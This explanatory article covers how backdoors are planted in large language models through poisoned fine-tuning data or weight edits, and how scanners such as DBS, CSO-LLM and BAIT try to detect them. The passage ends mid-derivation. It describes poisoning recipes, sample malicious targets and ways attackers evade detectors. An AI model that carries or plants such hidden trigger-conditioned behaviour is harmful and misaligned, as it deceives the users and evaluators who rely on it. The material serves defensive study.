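# Scanning Large Language Models for Backdoors by Reconstructing the Attacker's Target Output

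## What a backdoor in a language model is and what a scanner must decide

A backdoor in a large language model is a hidden rule in the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. When the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model produces output that an attacker chose beforehand. Otherwise, it answers much as any other model would. The idea predates chatbots. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces it to a 2013 paper by Geigel, who hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a specific trigger sequence. Some papers call a backdoor a "trojan".

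Backdoor scanning examines a finished model to decide whether it carries such a rule. Many scanners search for the trigger. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues instead try to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output without finding the trigger. This approach depends on how language models produce text.

### Text as a chain of predictions

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, 32,000 in Meta's LLaMA2 and 256,000 in Google's Gemma. Given any text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the software picks a token (the most probable one, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special end-of-sequence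 token or the text reaches a length limit.

Because each token depends on everything before it, the probability of a whole response is a product. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $m$ tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as tokens are added. A seven-token response has probability 0.21 if each token has probability 0.8, and 0.93 if each has probability 0.99. A model that reliably produces one exact sentence must therefore give nearly every token in it a probability close to 1.

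Training adjusts the weights to make the responses in a dataset more probable. It does this by minimising a loss, which is the sum of $-\log P$ over the tokens of each response, averaged over the examples. A token at probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token at 0.99 adds 0.01. The loss does not depend on whether a response is true or harmless, so training also makes false or harmful responses more probable if an attacker puts them in the dataset.

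### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

In an example from Shen and colleagues, a user asks a model whom to vote for in the 2024 election, and the model replies that the choice depends on the user's own values. A second user asks the same question but mentions being an Asian immigrant and includes the tag "#election24#". The model now answers "Micheal! He is the best!" The trigger is the combination of "Asian" and "#election24#". The target, meaning the output the attacker wants, is the sentence praising Micheal. This target is fixed, which means the model produces the same or nearly the same text for every prompt that contains the trigger, whatever the user asked.

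The usual moment to plant such a rule is fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training in which someone adapts an existing model with a smaller set of prompt-and-response pairs. Out of $N$ pairs, the attacker inserts the trigger $b$ into $M$ prompts and replaces their responses with the target $a$. The poison rate is $\epsilon = M/N$, so 100 altered pairs among 10,000 make a rate of 1%. For most of the models they poisoned, Shen and colleagues used rates between 1% and 10%. They write the resulting loss as two parts:

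$$L(\theta) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{m} -\log P_\theta(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},\, x^{(j)} \oplus b)}_{\text{poisoned part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N-M}\sum_{i=1}^{N-M}\sum_{t=1}^{m} -\log P_\theta(y^{(i)}_t \mid y^{(i)}_1,\dots,y^{(i)}_{t-1},\, x^{(i)})}_{\text{clean part}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x \oplus b$ for a prompt with the trigger added. Lowering the poisoned part of the loss makes the model likely to praise Micheal whenever the trigger is present. Lowering the clean part keeps its other responses normal, which hides the backdoor. The formula gives the two parts equal weight, but a plain average over all $N$ examples would weight the poisoned part by $\epsilon$ and the clean part by $1-\epsilon$, so at a 1% poison rate the attack would supply only a small share of the training signal. For a two-keyword trigger like this one, the attacker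 also adds prompts that contain just one of the keywords and have normal responses, so that the model learns to produce the praise only when both are present.

In the poisoned part, each target token is conditioned partly on the target tokens before it. The model therefore learns the steps from "Micheal!" to "He" and from "He" to "is", as well as the step from trigger to target. BAIT exploits this side effect to scan for backdoors.

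An attacker can also insert a backdoor by rewriting selected weights directly instead of poisoning the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes one such attack, BadEdit, which uses only 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts.

The poison rate is also not a good guide to how hard an attack is. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.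 In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share.

Attackers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model produces the target. If the model praises Micheal on 190 of 200 triggered prompts, the rate is 95%. Souly and colleagues add two measures of stealth. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts containing a similar but wrong trigger. A backdoor that scores near 100% on all three will usually pass a standard evaluation because the test prompts don't contain the trigger.

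Many backdoors are more complicated than the Micheal case. Some of the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned produced random gibberish after the trigger, and others switched from English to German, so no single text was the target. Triggers also vary. *You Are the Trigger* cites work in which fine-tuning a model sets off the backdoor, and other work that spreads the trigger over several small strings in a conversation. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition broad enough to cover varied outputs. It defines a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy, with outputs drawn from a target distribution when the trigger is present and from a baseline distribution when it is absent. A fixed target is the special case in which the target distribution puts nearly all its probability on one text.

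### Why people check models they did not train

Most organisations download or buy a language model rather than train one from scratch, and they often fine-tune it further. The training data usually stays with the model's maker, which is why, according to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI focuses on inspecting finished models. In the attack they describe, someone downloads a popular model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it, and uploads the result under a similar name. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also warns of attackers who fine-tune existing models on poisoned data. The New Zealand NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which cyber agencies from eight countries issued jointly in March 2026, lists backdoor poisoning among the risks of third-party models and notes that such changes can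 be hard to detect before testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that people share and reuse models because training is expensive, so an attacker who compromises one popular model reaches many downstream users.

As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in the wild, and running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories had turned up no coordinated attack. People have found malware in repositories, meaning code inside a model file that runs when someone loads it. Microsoft's plain-language account of its own backdoor scanner treats this as a separate problem, because malware scanning looks for malicious code and a poisoned model contains none, only weights that encode a rule. The failure to find backdoors is some evidence that they are rare, but it is weaker than it looks because the detectors are imperfect. For now, the argument for scanning rests mostly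 on how little effort the attack takes in the laboratory.

### What the scanner has to work with

In the setting of Shen and colleagues, the defender has the finished model and a small set of clean prompts (20 by default), which are ordinary requests without the trigger. The defender has no poisoned examples, knows neither the trigger nor the target, and cannot assume a length for either. The scanner must use the model and prompts to compute a score, then compare it with a threshold to classify the model as clean or backdoored. The task is easier for the defender in one respect, because the setting mainly concerns backdoors with a fixed target.

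Deciding whether a model has a backdoor is hard because clean models also have quirks. Reese and colleagues point out that a network that consistently gets one kind of input wrong may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Similarly, a scanner could flag a clean language model because it completes a stock phrase, learned from innocent data, with great confidence.

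What a scanner can compute also depends on the defender's access to the model:

- **Weight access** means holding the model files. The defender can inspect the model's internal activity and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output.
- **Soft-label black-box access** means sending prompts to the model and reading its next-token probabilities, without the files. BAIT needs no more than this. Commercial services may reveal only part of the list: OpenAI's interface gave Shen and colleagues the 20 most probable tokens at each step.
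- **Text-only access** yields the finished response and nothing else. A tester could estimate probabilities by sending the same prompt many times, but it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a token of probability 0.01 even once.

Anyone with a model's weights can also read its output probabilities and generated text, so a scanner that needs only the probabilities or the text works in more places. Microsoft's scanner needs the weights, so it cannot check a proprietary model that customers reach only through an online interface.

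Scanning also differs from filtering and removal, although all three are called backdoor defence. A run-time filter inspects incoming prompts without changing the model. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter called ONION, which measures how much each token affects a prompt's perplexity (roughly, how unlikely the text is according to a language model). ONION works on short, odd strings such as "cf" but works poorly when the trigger is a whole natural sentence. A filter must also run for as long as the model is in service, whereas a scan can take place once, before deployment.

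Removal changes the weights, for instance by further fine-tuning or by pruning suspicious neurons. It always lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, Reese and colleagues note, even if the model was clean, and it is not guaranteed to remove the backdoor. In work by Hubinger and colleagues that Bullwinkel and colleagues build on, several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A scan can also miss a backdoor, but it does not damage the model, and a buyer who gets a warning can use another model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also lists cleaning the training data as a defence, but this requires access to the data.

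### How to measure a scanner

A scanner's performance is measured across models, not across prompts as the attack success rate is, so testing a scanner requires a collection of models that the testers already know to be backdoored or clean. Suppose a scanner examines ten models. The five backdoored models get scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.72 and 0.58, and the five clean ones get 0.94, 0.61, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.31. With a threshold of 0.9, the scanner flags four models, three of them correctly. With a threshold of 0.55, it flags seven, five of them correctly.

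| Measure | Meaning | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged models that are backdoored | 3/4 = 0.75 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Recall | Share of backdoored models that the scanner flags | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| False positive rate | Share of clean models that the scanner flags | 1/5 = 0.20 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
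| ROC-AUC | Chance that a random backdoored model outscores a random clean one | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Unlike the other metrics, ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold. Pairing every backdoored model with every clean one gives 25 pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in 21 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.84. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

TrojAI settled on ROC-AUC by trial and error. The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which compares a predicted probability with the truth and penalises confident mistakes very heavily. According to Reese and colleagues, teams spent considerable time calibrating their probabilities and learned to clip extreme values to avoid the worst penalties. ROC-AUC removed that incentive because it depends only on the order of the scores. However, a user can't work out from a good ROC-AUC where to set the threshold,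 and a scanner that ranks one family of models perfectly may need a different threshold for the next.

Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common backdoors are in the collection. About half of the models that TrojAI built contained one, but the share in a public repository is presumably far smaller. If a scanner with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 2% is run on 100,000 models, of which 100 are backdoored, it catches 99 of them but also flags 1,998 clean models. Fewer than one in twenty of the flagged models has a backdoor. On a test set where half the models are backdoored, the same scanner would have a precision of 98%.

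Scanners that reconstruct the target are also judged on how closely the recovered text matches the true target. The common measure is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1. In its standard form, it takes the shares of single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs in the recovered text that also occur in the true text, combines them in a geometric mean, and lowers the result if the recovered text is shorter than the true text. Suppose a scanner recovers "Micheal! He is the worst!" when the true target is "Micheal! He is the best!" Counting punctuation marks as words, the four shares are 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, and BLEU is 0.64. The recovered text means the opposite of the target despite this overlap, so a BLEU score is best read alongside the recovered text.

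## Searching for the trigger: possible with a few labels, hard with open-ended text

Early backdoor scanners examined classifiers, which are models that give each input one label from a fixed list. A classifier that sorts film reviews into "positive" and "negative" leaves an attacker only two possible targets, so a scanner can try both. For each label, it searches for text that makes the model choose that label whatever the review says. Researchers call this trigger inversion. Recent versions also work on large language models that act as classifiers, but the method is much harder to apply when the model can answer with any text.

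### The recipe for classifiers

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), worked out the recipe on image classifiers, where the trigger might be a white square in the corner of a picture. They describe a backdoor as a shortcut. A clean model will call a wolf, a bird and a dolphin "dog" only after large changes to the pictures. If the model has a backdoor for "dog", the same small square is enough for all three. Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest single change that moves every input to label $i$. If $t$ is the target label and $|T|$ is the size of the trigger, then

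$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \neq t} \delta_i$$

The first part holds whenever the trigger works on every input. The second is an assumption about attackers, who want small triggers because large ones are easy to notice. The scan follows directly from the inequality:

1. Take one label and use gradients to find the smallest patch that moves the clean images of all other labels to it.
2. Repeat this for every label.
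3. Compare the sizes of the patches, and flag the model if one of them is far smaller than the rest.

In one backdoored traffic-sign classifier, the median patch size was 64.5, but label 33 needed a patch of only 16.1. The gap was 3.65 times the typical spread of the sizes. This test needs no clean model because it compares each label with the others, but it works only if most of them have no backdoor.

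Text makes the first step much harder because a word cannot be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers from a lookup table. Gradient descent can adjust those numbers, but almost no list of numbers corresponds to a real word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model with the trigger "immensity". A search over embeddings found one that flipped all 20 test sentences to the target label, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them.

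Several search methods try to stay close to real tokens. Researchers developed the following four for adversarial inputs or prompt design, and others later adapted them to look for backdoors:

- UAT uses the gradient to estimate which token swap would lower the loss most, and then makes that swap. Every step is a real sequence of tokens, but the estimate is a straight-line approximation and is often wrong.
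- GCG uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist of swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best.
- PEZ adjusts continuous embeddings, but rounds them to the nearest real tokens each time it runs the model.
- GBDA gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position of the trigger and optimises those probabilities. At the end, the scanner tests the most probable tokens and their combinations.

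PICCOLO resembles GBDA but works with whole words, since a tokeniser may split one word into several tokens. It also does not need to recover the exact trigger, because after the search it checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely trigger words. Liu and colleagues tested it on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, and report a ROC-AUC of around 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA.

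Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, introduced a method called DBS. (Guangyu Shen was also the lead author of BAIT.) DBS fills each trigger position with a weighted mixture of all the token embeddings. The weight of token $j$ depends on an adjustable number $w_j$ and a temperature $\lambda$:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\lambda)}$$

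If two tokens' values of $w$ differ by 1, the larger weight is only 1.6 times the smaller at $\lambda = 2$ but about 22,000 times the smaller at $\lambda = 0.1$. A high temperature therefore gives a smooth problem whose solution is a blend of many words. A low temperature gives a solution close to a single word, but the search easily gets stuck.

DBS starts with a high temperature and halves it whenever the loss is below a set bound. If the loss stays above the bound, DBS raises the temperature fivefold, up to a maximum of 2, adds random noise and tries again. Unlike in most optimisation problems, a large loss here shows that a better solution exists, because the attacker trained the model until the true trigger gave a very small loss. A candidate with a large loss therefore cannot be the trigger.

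The test models from three TrojAI rounds covered sentiment analysis, the labelling of names, and question answering. DBS classified between 90.5% and 95.4% of them correctly, and UAT between 78.3% and 89.7%. Shen and colleagues also used the triggers that DBS had found to repair 60 backdoored models by training the backdoors away. The average attack success rate fell from over 95% to under 10% on each task, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

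An attacker who knows about DBS could try to evade it by stopping training on triggered examples before their loss gets very small. In the strongest version of this attack that Shen and colleagues tried, detection accuracy fell to between 55% and 65%, not far from guessing. But the attack success rate also fell, to between 43% and 53%, so this kind of evasion made the backdoor unreliable as well as hard to find.

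### Words that already belong to a label

A large language model can act as a classifier if the user asks "Is this review positive or negative?" and compares the probabilities of the two answers. But some words make a label more likely for legitimate reasons. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review raises the probability of "positive" in any competent model, backdoored or not. A trigger search that looks for the words with the largest effect will find these first, whether or not it uses gradients.

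Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, tried to screen such words out. Their method, BABI, gives each candidate trigger $z$ a score with two parts. The first is the margin $M_t(z)$. For every clean example whose true label $s$ is not the suspected target $t$, it takes the probability of $s$ minus the probability of $t$ once $z$ is in the prompt, and averages the results. It is near 1 when the model still gives the right answers with confidence, and near −1 when the model confidently answers $t$ every time. The second part, $K_t(z)$, compares the model's internal activations for $z$ with those for clean examples of label $t$. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The score is

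$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$$

with $\lambda = 40$ in the main experiments. A low score marks a candidate that changes the answer to $t$ without resembling ordinary examples of $t$. The search proceeds as follows for each label:

1. Discard the tokens that the original model, before fine-tuning, already ties strongly to a label. The thresholds removed 3,088 positive tokens and 3,028 negative ones.
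2. Score each remaining token as a one-token trigger and keep the best 20.
3. Extend those 20 by one token, trying every remaining token and different orders, and keep the best 20 again. Repeat until the candidates have three tokens.
4. Take the five best candidates, and measure how often and how confidently they flip clean examples to the label. Flag the model if these figures are unusually high for one label.

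Li and colleagues tried this on ten copies of Google's Flan-T5-small, which they had fine-tuned on film reviews. Five copies had a backdoor with the trigger "Tell me seriously." and the target "positive". In all five, "seriously" was among the top five single tokens. They give three-token rankings for two models. The full phrase ranked first in one, ahead of "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", and second in the other. The detection figures also separated all five backdoored models from the clean ones.

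These results show that the search can find a real trigger, which earlier papers had rarely checked. But the experiment was very small, with one trigger and one model type. It did not separately test a one-token trigger or compare the search with rival methods.

The same group ran a much larger test the next year in *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper first shows that the margin alone is a poor way to find the trigger. In a Flan-T5-small model with the same trigger, "seriously", the token that pushed the model most strongly towards "positive" was "Effective", and "seriously" ranked 830th. A simple blacklist of strongly positive tokens would probably have removed the trigger too, because the backdoored model gave "positive" a probability of at least 0.98 when it saw "seriously" alone.

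CSO-LLM instead looks at the direction in which a candidate moves the model's internal state. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations at one chosen layer for a clean example $x$ of another label, and let $x'$ be a clean example of label $t$. The penalty $C_t(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between

$$\phi(x + z) - \phi(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(x') - \phi(x)$$

The first difference is the shift the candidate causes. The second points from, say, a negative review towards a genuinely positive one. A word such as "magnificent" moves the state in roughly that direction, so its penalty is high. The phrase "Tell me seriously" changes the answer without moving the state in that direction, so its penalty is low.

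The full score is $J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z)$, and a lower score is again more suspicious. With $\lambda = 50$, "Effective" scores $0.241 + 50 \times 0.327 = 16.6$, and "seriously" scores $0.798 + 50 \times 0.100 = 5.8$. "Effective" drops from 1st place to 2,354th, and "seriously" rises from 830th to 2nd.

The rest of the search is similar to BABI's. It keeps the best 20 candidates, adds one token at a time, and stops when another token barely improves the score. It then averages the margins of the five best candidates for each label. With two labels, it flags a model if the target's average probability exceeds the true label's by more than 0.9. With five or more, it checks whether the most suspicious label is a statistical outlier.

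The defender still has to choose the layer and $\lambda$, but has no known backdoored models to tune them on. Li and colleagues therefore copy the suspect model and plant a backdoor with the trigger "nb cf" in some of the copies. They choose the settings that best detect this known backdoor and then scan the original. The method still works if the original already has a backdoor, since the copies with the planted one then have two.

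Li and colleagues tested CSO-LLM on two sizes each of Flan-T5 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The models sorted either film reviews from the SST-2 dataset into two labels or Yahoo questions into seven topics. Each setting had ten backdoored models, with either the one-token trigger "mb" or the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". "Dirty-label" attacks added the trigger to examples with other labels and changed those labels to the target, while "clean-label" attacks added it to examples that already had the target label.

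The results below are for Qwen3-0.6B under dirty-label attacks at the higher poison rate. Each is the number of trigger tokens in the best candidate, summed over ten models.

| Method | "Tell me seriously", SST-2 | "Tell me seriously", Yahoo | "mb", SST-2 | "mb", Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 30/30 | 29/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Margin only | 1/30 | 9/30 | 1/10 | 10/10 |
| UAT | 1/30 | 0/30 | 8/10 | 0/10 |
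| DBS | 0/30 | 3/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| PICCOLO | 2/30 | 1/30 | not tested | not tested |
| GBDA | 0/30 | 0/30 | 1/10 | 0/10 |

Across all settings, CSO-LLM recovered 22 to 30 of the 30 tokens for the longer trigger and 8 to 10 of the 10 for the shorter one. The best baseline on the longer trigger, which used CSO-LLM's search with a cruder penalty, recovered at most 18. Several baselines found "mb" in some settings but not others.

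The scores count recovered tokens, which is more generous than counting whole triggers. A score of 25 out of 30 means that the scanner recovered the full phrase in five to eight of the ten models. Two of the baselines also have identical results in three experiments with different models or datasets. This is probably a copying error, so their exact scores may be wrong. But the gap between CSO-LLM and the other methods is too large and consistent for such an error to explain.

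On Qwen3-4B with the Yahoo data, CSO-LLM flagged 38 of 40 backdoored models and named the right target, but it also flagged one of ten clean models. DBS flagged 15 of the 40 backdoored models and nine of the ten clean ones. DBS did far better in its original paper, where its developers set the detection threshold using models they knew to be clean or backdoored. Part of the gap may come from the lack of such models in this harder setting.

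CSO-LLM is accurate but slow. By its developers' formula for running time, a search for a three-token trigger takes as long as 101 passes through the vocabulary for each label. With the roughly 58,000 English tokens they allowed for Qwen3, that is about 6 million candidates per label, compared with about 200 trillion if it tried every three-token phrase. Even so, scanning one copy of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 took 1,400 minutes, almost a day, on an A100 GPU. A second version of CSO-LLM, which optimises embeddings without turning them into words, took 20 minutes and detected backdoors nearly as well, but it can't identify the trigger.

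An attacker could try to exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that is associated with the target label. CSO-LLM still detected all ten models when the trigger was "magnificent", but none when it was "fabulous magnificent". But such a trigger makes the backdoor less specific. Other positive words, such as "excellent", set it off with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for "Tell me seriously". The run-time filter ONION also removed both trigger words from the prompts.

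A language model can also be used to guess the trigger. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) prompt Llama-3.3-70B to insert possible triggers into clean sentences, score the results by the victim model's loss, and feed the scores back so it can refine its guess. They then retrain the victim on sentences that contain the guessed trigger but have correct labels. Over 12 combinations of attack and dataset, the average attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 14.3%. However, this is more a repair method than a scanner, and it needs the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a model rarely has. The victims were also small BERT classifiers, with a poison rate of 20% in the main tests.

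### A target that could be any sentence

All these scanners start by assuming a target label and then look for its trigger. A chatbot has no list of labels to go through. In the BAIT paper, Shen and colleagues count "Micheal! He is the best" as seven tokens. With LLaMA2's 32,000-token vocabulary, the number of possible targets of that length is

$$32{,}000^7 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{31}$$

At one second per target, trying them all would take about $10^{24}$ years. A scanner could skip most of these sequences because they are gibberish, but the number of sensible sentences is still enormous.

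Even a defender who knew the exact target would find it hard to find the trigger. They would have to search for the $b$ that minimises the poisoned part of the attacker's training loss, using their own clean prompts $x^{(i)}$ in place of the attacker's.

Shen and colleagues name three difficulties, the first two of which also arise when scanning classifiers. The first is discreteness, meaning that the trigger must consist of real tokens, so ordinary gradient descent does not apply. The second is universality, meaning that one trigger has to work on every prompt. Most automated jailbreaks, which search for text that gets a model to ignore its safety training, solve an easier problem because their text only has to work on one prompt.

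The third difficulty comes from the length of the target. A trigger for a classifier has to raise the probability of one answer, but a trigger for a seven-token sentence has to make seven tokens likely in the right order. Shen and colleagues treat each token as a separate objective. Changing a word in the trigger may make the fourth token more likely and the first less likely. When the model generates text, one early wrong token can change the rest of the response.

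Since going through all the targets is impossible, Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the target together. The idea is that the true trigger makes the model respond to every prompt with the same text. A scanner can therefore look for a trigger that makes the responses agree, without deciding in advance what they should be. The search builds up the target one token at a time:

1. Start with an arbitrary trigger and add it to every clean prompt.
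2. Adjust the trigger until the model's probabilities for the first response token are as similar as possible across the prompts.
3. Take the token with the highest total probability as the first target token, $\hat a_1$, and append it to every prompt.
4. Adjust the trigger again so that the probabilities for the second token agree, while keeping $\hat a_1$ likely. Choose $\hat a_2$ in the same way, and continue up to a maximum length.

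In phase $t$, the trigger should minimise

$$L_t(b) = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{KL}\!\left[P(Y_t \mid \hat a_{<t},\, x^{(i)} \oplus b)\,\big\|\,P(Y_t \mid \hat a_{<t},\, x^{(j)} \oplus b)\right] + \sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} -\log P(\hat a_k \mid \hat a_{<k},\, x^{(i)} \oplus b)$$

Here $Y_t$ is the next token and $\hat a_{<t}$ are the target tokens chosen so far. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The first sum compares every prompt with every other one, making 380 comparisons for 20 prompts. The second sum is needed because a trigger changed to suit the fifth token may no longer produce the first four. This sum is empty in the first phase and covers nine tokens on every prompt in the tenth.

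To test the search, Shen and colleagues put a backdoor into LLaMA2-7B with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and the target "animal cruelty is a normal and acceptable practice". They ran GCG, PEZ, UAT and DBS on the joint objective for ten phases of 100 steps each. The loss swung up and down for all four methods, especially when the phase changed. For PEZ, for example, it peaked around steps 200 and 500. All four methods ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1.

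The figure of 0.1 shows that the backdoor worked and that a far better solution existed than any the four methods found. Shen and colleagues suggest that each additional target token makes the optimisation problem more rugged, until the gradients no longer guide the search. DBS did no better than the other methods, even though it was designed to recognise and escape such dead ends.

This test covered only one model, and each phase ran for just a hundred steps, so a longer search might have got closer. But Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran these four methods and GBDA on a larger collection of models, looking for triggers of 10 tokens and targets of 20. They had planned to count how often a recovered trigger made the model produce exactly the recovered target. For almost every model, this never happened, so they measured word overlap instead. Even then, the methods detected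 backdoors only a little better than guessing, with an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61.

The joint objective has another weakness, which a better optimiser would not fix. It rewards any text that makes the responses agree, including ordinary instructions. If every prompt ends with "Reply only with the word yes", even a clean model will give much the same response each time. After a successful search, a defender would therefore still have to distinguish a hidden trigger from an ordinary instruction. The word "magnificent" raised the same problem, but CSO-LLM's remedy is hard to apply here because it relies on clean examples of the target label, and no such set of examples exists for an unknown sentence.

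Li and colleagues expect that CSO-LLM could handle a fixed list of longer responses, but describe unrestricted text as a much more ambitious goal. Trigger search still has some promise in chatbots, since Microsoft's scanner takes candidate triggers from training text that the model has memorised, rather than optimising them from scratch. BAIT searches only for the target output.

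## BAIT: recovering the whole target from its first token

Poisoned training teaches a model to predict each token of the target from the ones before it, and the model tends to do this even when the trigger is absent. If a scanner asks an ordinary question and starts the answer with "Micheal", a model with the "Micheal! He is the best!" backdoor will usually produce the rest of the target.

Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a target that tells the user to click a malicious link for more information. They add "Click" after three unrelated prompts, which ask for two national parks in the USA, a simple meal for children, and the latest news. A clean model continues differently each time, with an invitation to explore natural wonders, a meal idea, and a news update. The backdoored model gives the same malicious link all three times. BAIT looks for this agreement across unrelated prompts.

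The target's first token is unknown, but the scanner can try every token in the vocabulary. LLaMA2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, far fewer than the number of possible target sentences.

This shortcut doesn't work for classifiers. A classifier's target is a single label, so the attacker creates only one link, from the trigger to that label, and keeps the trigger secret. In the lecture slides *Large Language Model Security*, Tao, one of BAIT's developers, attributes the difference to LLMs' next-word training.

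Shen and colleagues call this property target token causality, although it is a claim about conditional probabilities, not about cause and effect in any stronger sense. Their proof of it (Theorem 4.4) contains a mistake that is easy to fix and depends on some assumptions that are harder to defend.

### The two assumptions

The uniqueness assumption is that the trigger and the target occur only in the poisoned part of the training data. Shen and colleagues support it by noting that no example in Alpaca or Self-Instruct, the two public instruction datasets they used for fine-tuning, contains both "Asian" and "#election24#". This evidence covers only the trigger, but the proof depends more on the target. The attacker's full target sentence is very unlikely to appear in clean data, but its opening words may well appear there.

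The uniform-convergence assumption is that the model has learned every token of a training response equally well. Let $\alpha$ be the average probability that the model gives the whole target when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ the average probability that it gives the training response to a clean prompt. For responses of $m$ tokens, each target token then has a probability of about $\alpha^{1/m}$ and each clean token about $\beta^{1/m}$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $m = 10$, these are 0.98 and 0.83.

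To test this, Shen and colleagues poisoned four models and measured the probabilities of the first ten tokens on 2,000 sampled training examples. The target tokens fitted the assumption well. In LLaMA2-7B, for instance, each had a probability of about 1, as predicted. Clean tokens fitted less well. For the same model, the predicted probability was 0.81 at every step, but the measured values ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. This poorer fit matters little because $\beta$ has very little influence on the final bound.

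### Deriving the bound

Let $W = 1$ if the prompt $X$ contains the trigger and $W = 0$ if it does not, and let $a_{<t}$ stand for the target tokens before $a_t$. The theorem concerns the average probability of the next target token once the earlier ones are in place:

$$Q(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, X)\right]$$

The average runs over all training prompts, nearly all of which lack the trigger. The proof starts by splitting the probability according to whether the trigger is present:

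$$P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, X) = P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, X, W{=}1)\,P(W{=}1 \mid a_{<t}, X) + P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, X, W{=}0)\,P(W{=}0 \mid a_{<t}, X)$$

The last term cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound with two factors. By the uniform-convergence assumption, $P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, X, W{=}1)$ is about $\alpha^{1/m}$. The other factor is the probability that the trigger was present, given that the response so far matches the target. Bayes' rule gives

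$$P(W{=}1 \mid a_{<t}, X) = \frac{\epsilon A_{t-1}}{\epsilon A_{t-1} + (1-\epsilon) B_{t-1}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the poison rate, $A_{t-1}$ is the probability of the first $t-1$ target tokens with the trigger, and $B_{t-1}$ is their probability without it. $A_{t-1}$ is about $\alpha^{(t-1)/m}$. $B_{t-1}$ can't exceed the probability that a clean response starts with $a_1$, which Shen and colleagues estimate by taking the probability left over from the correct first token and dividing it evenly among all the other tokens in the vocabulary $V$:

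$$r = \frac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}$$

Multiplying the two factors gives

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,r}$$

Shen and colleagues apply their theorem to a LLaMA3-8B model with $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 10$. LLaMA3's vocabulary has 128,257 tokens, so $r$ is about 1 in 740,000. The poisoned term then makes up almost all of the denominator, so the implied probability that the trigger was present is above 0.999, and the bound is about 0.98 for every token after the first.

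The printed theorem gives a lower figure, because its numerator is squared:

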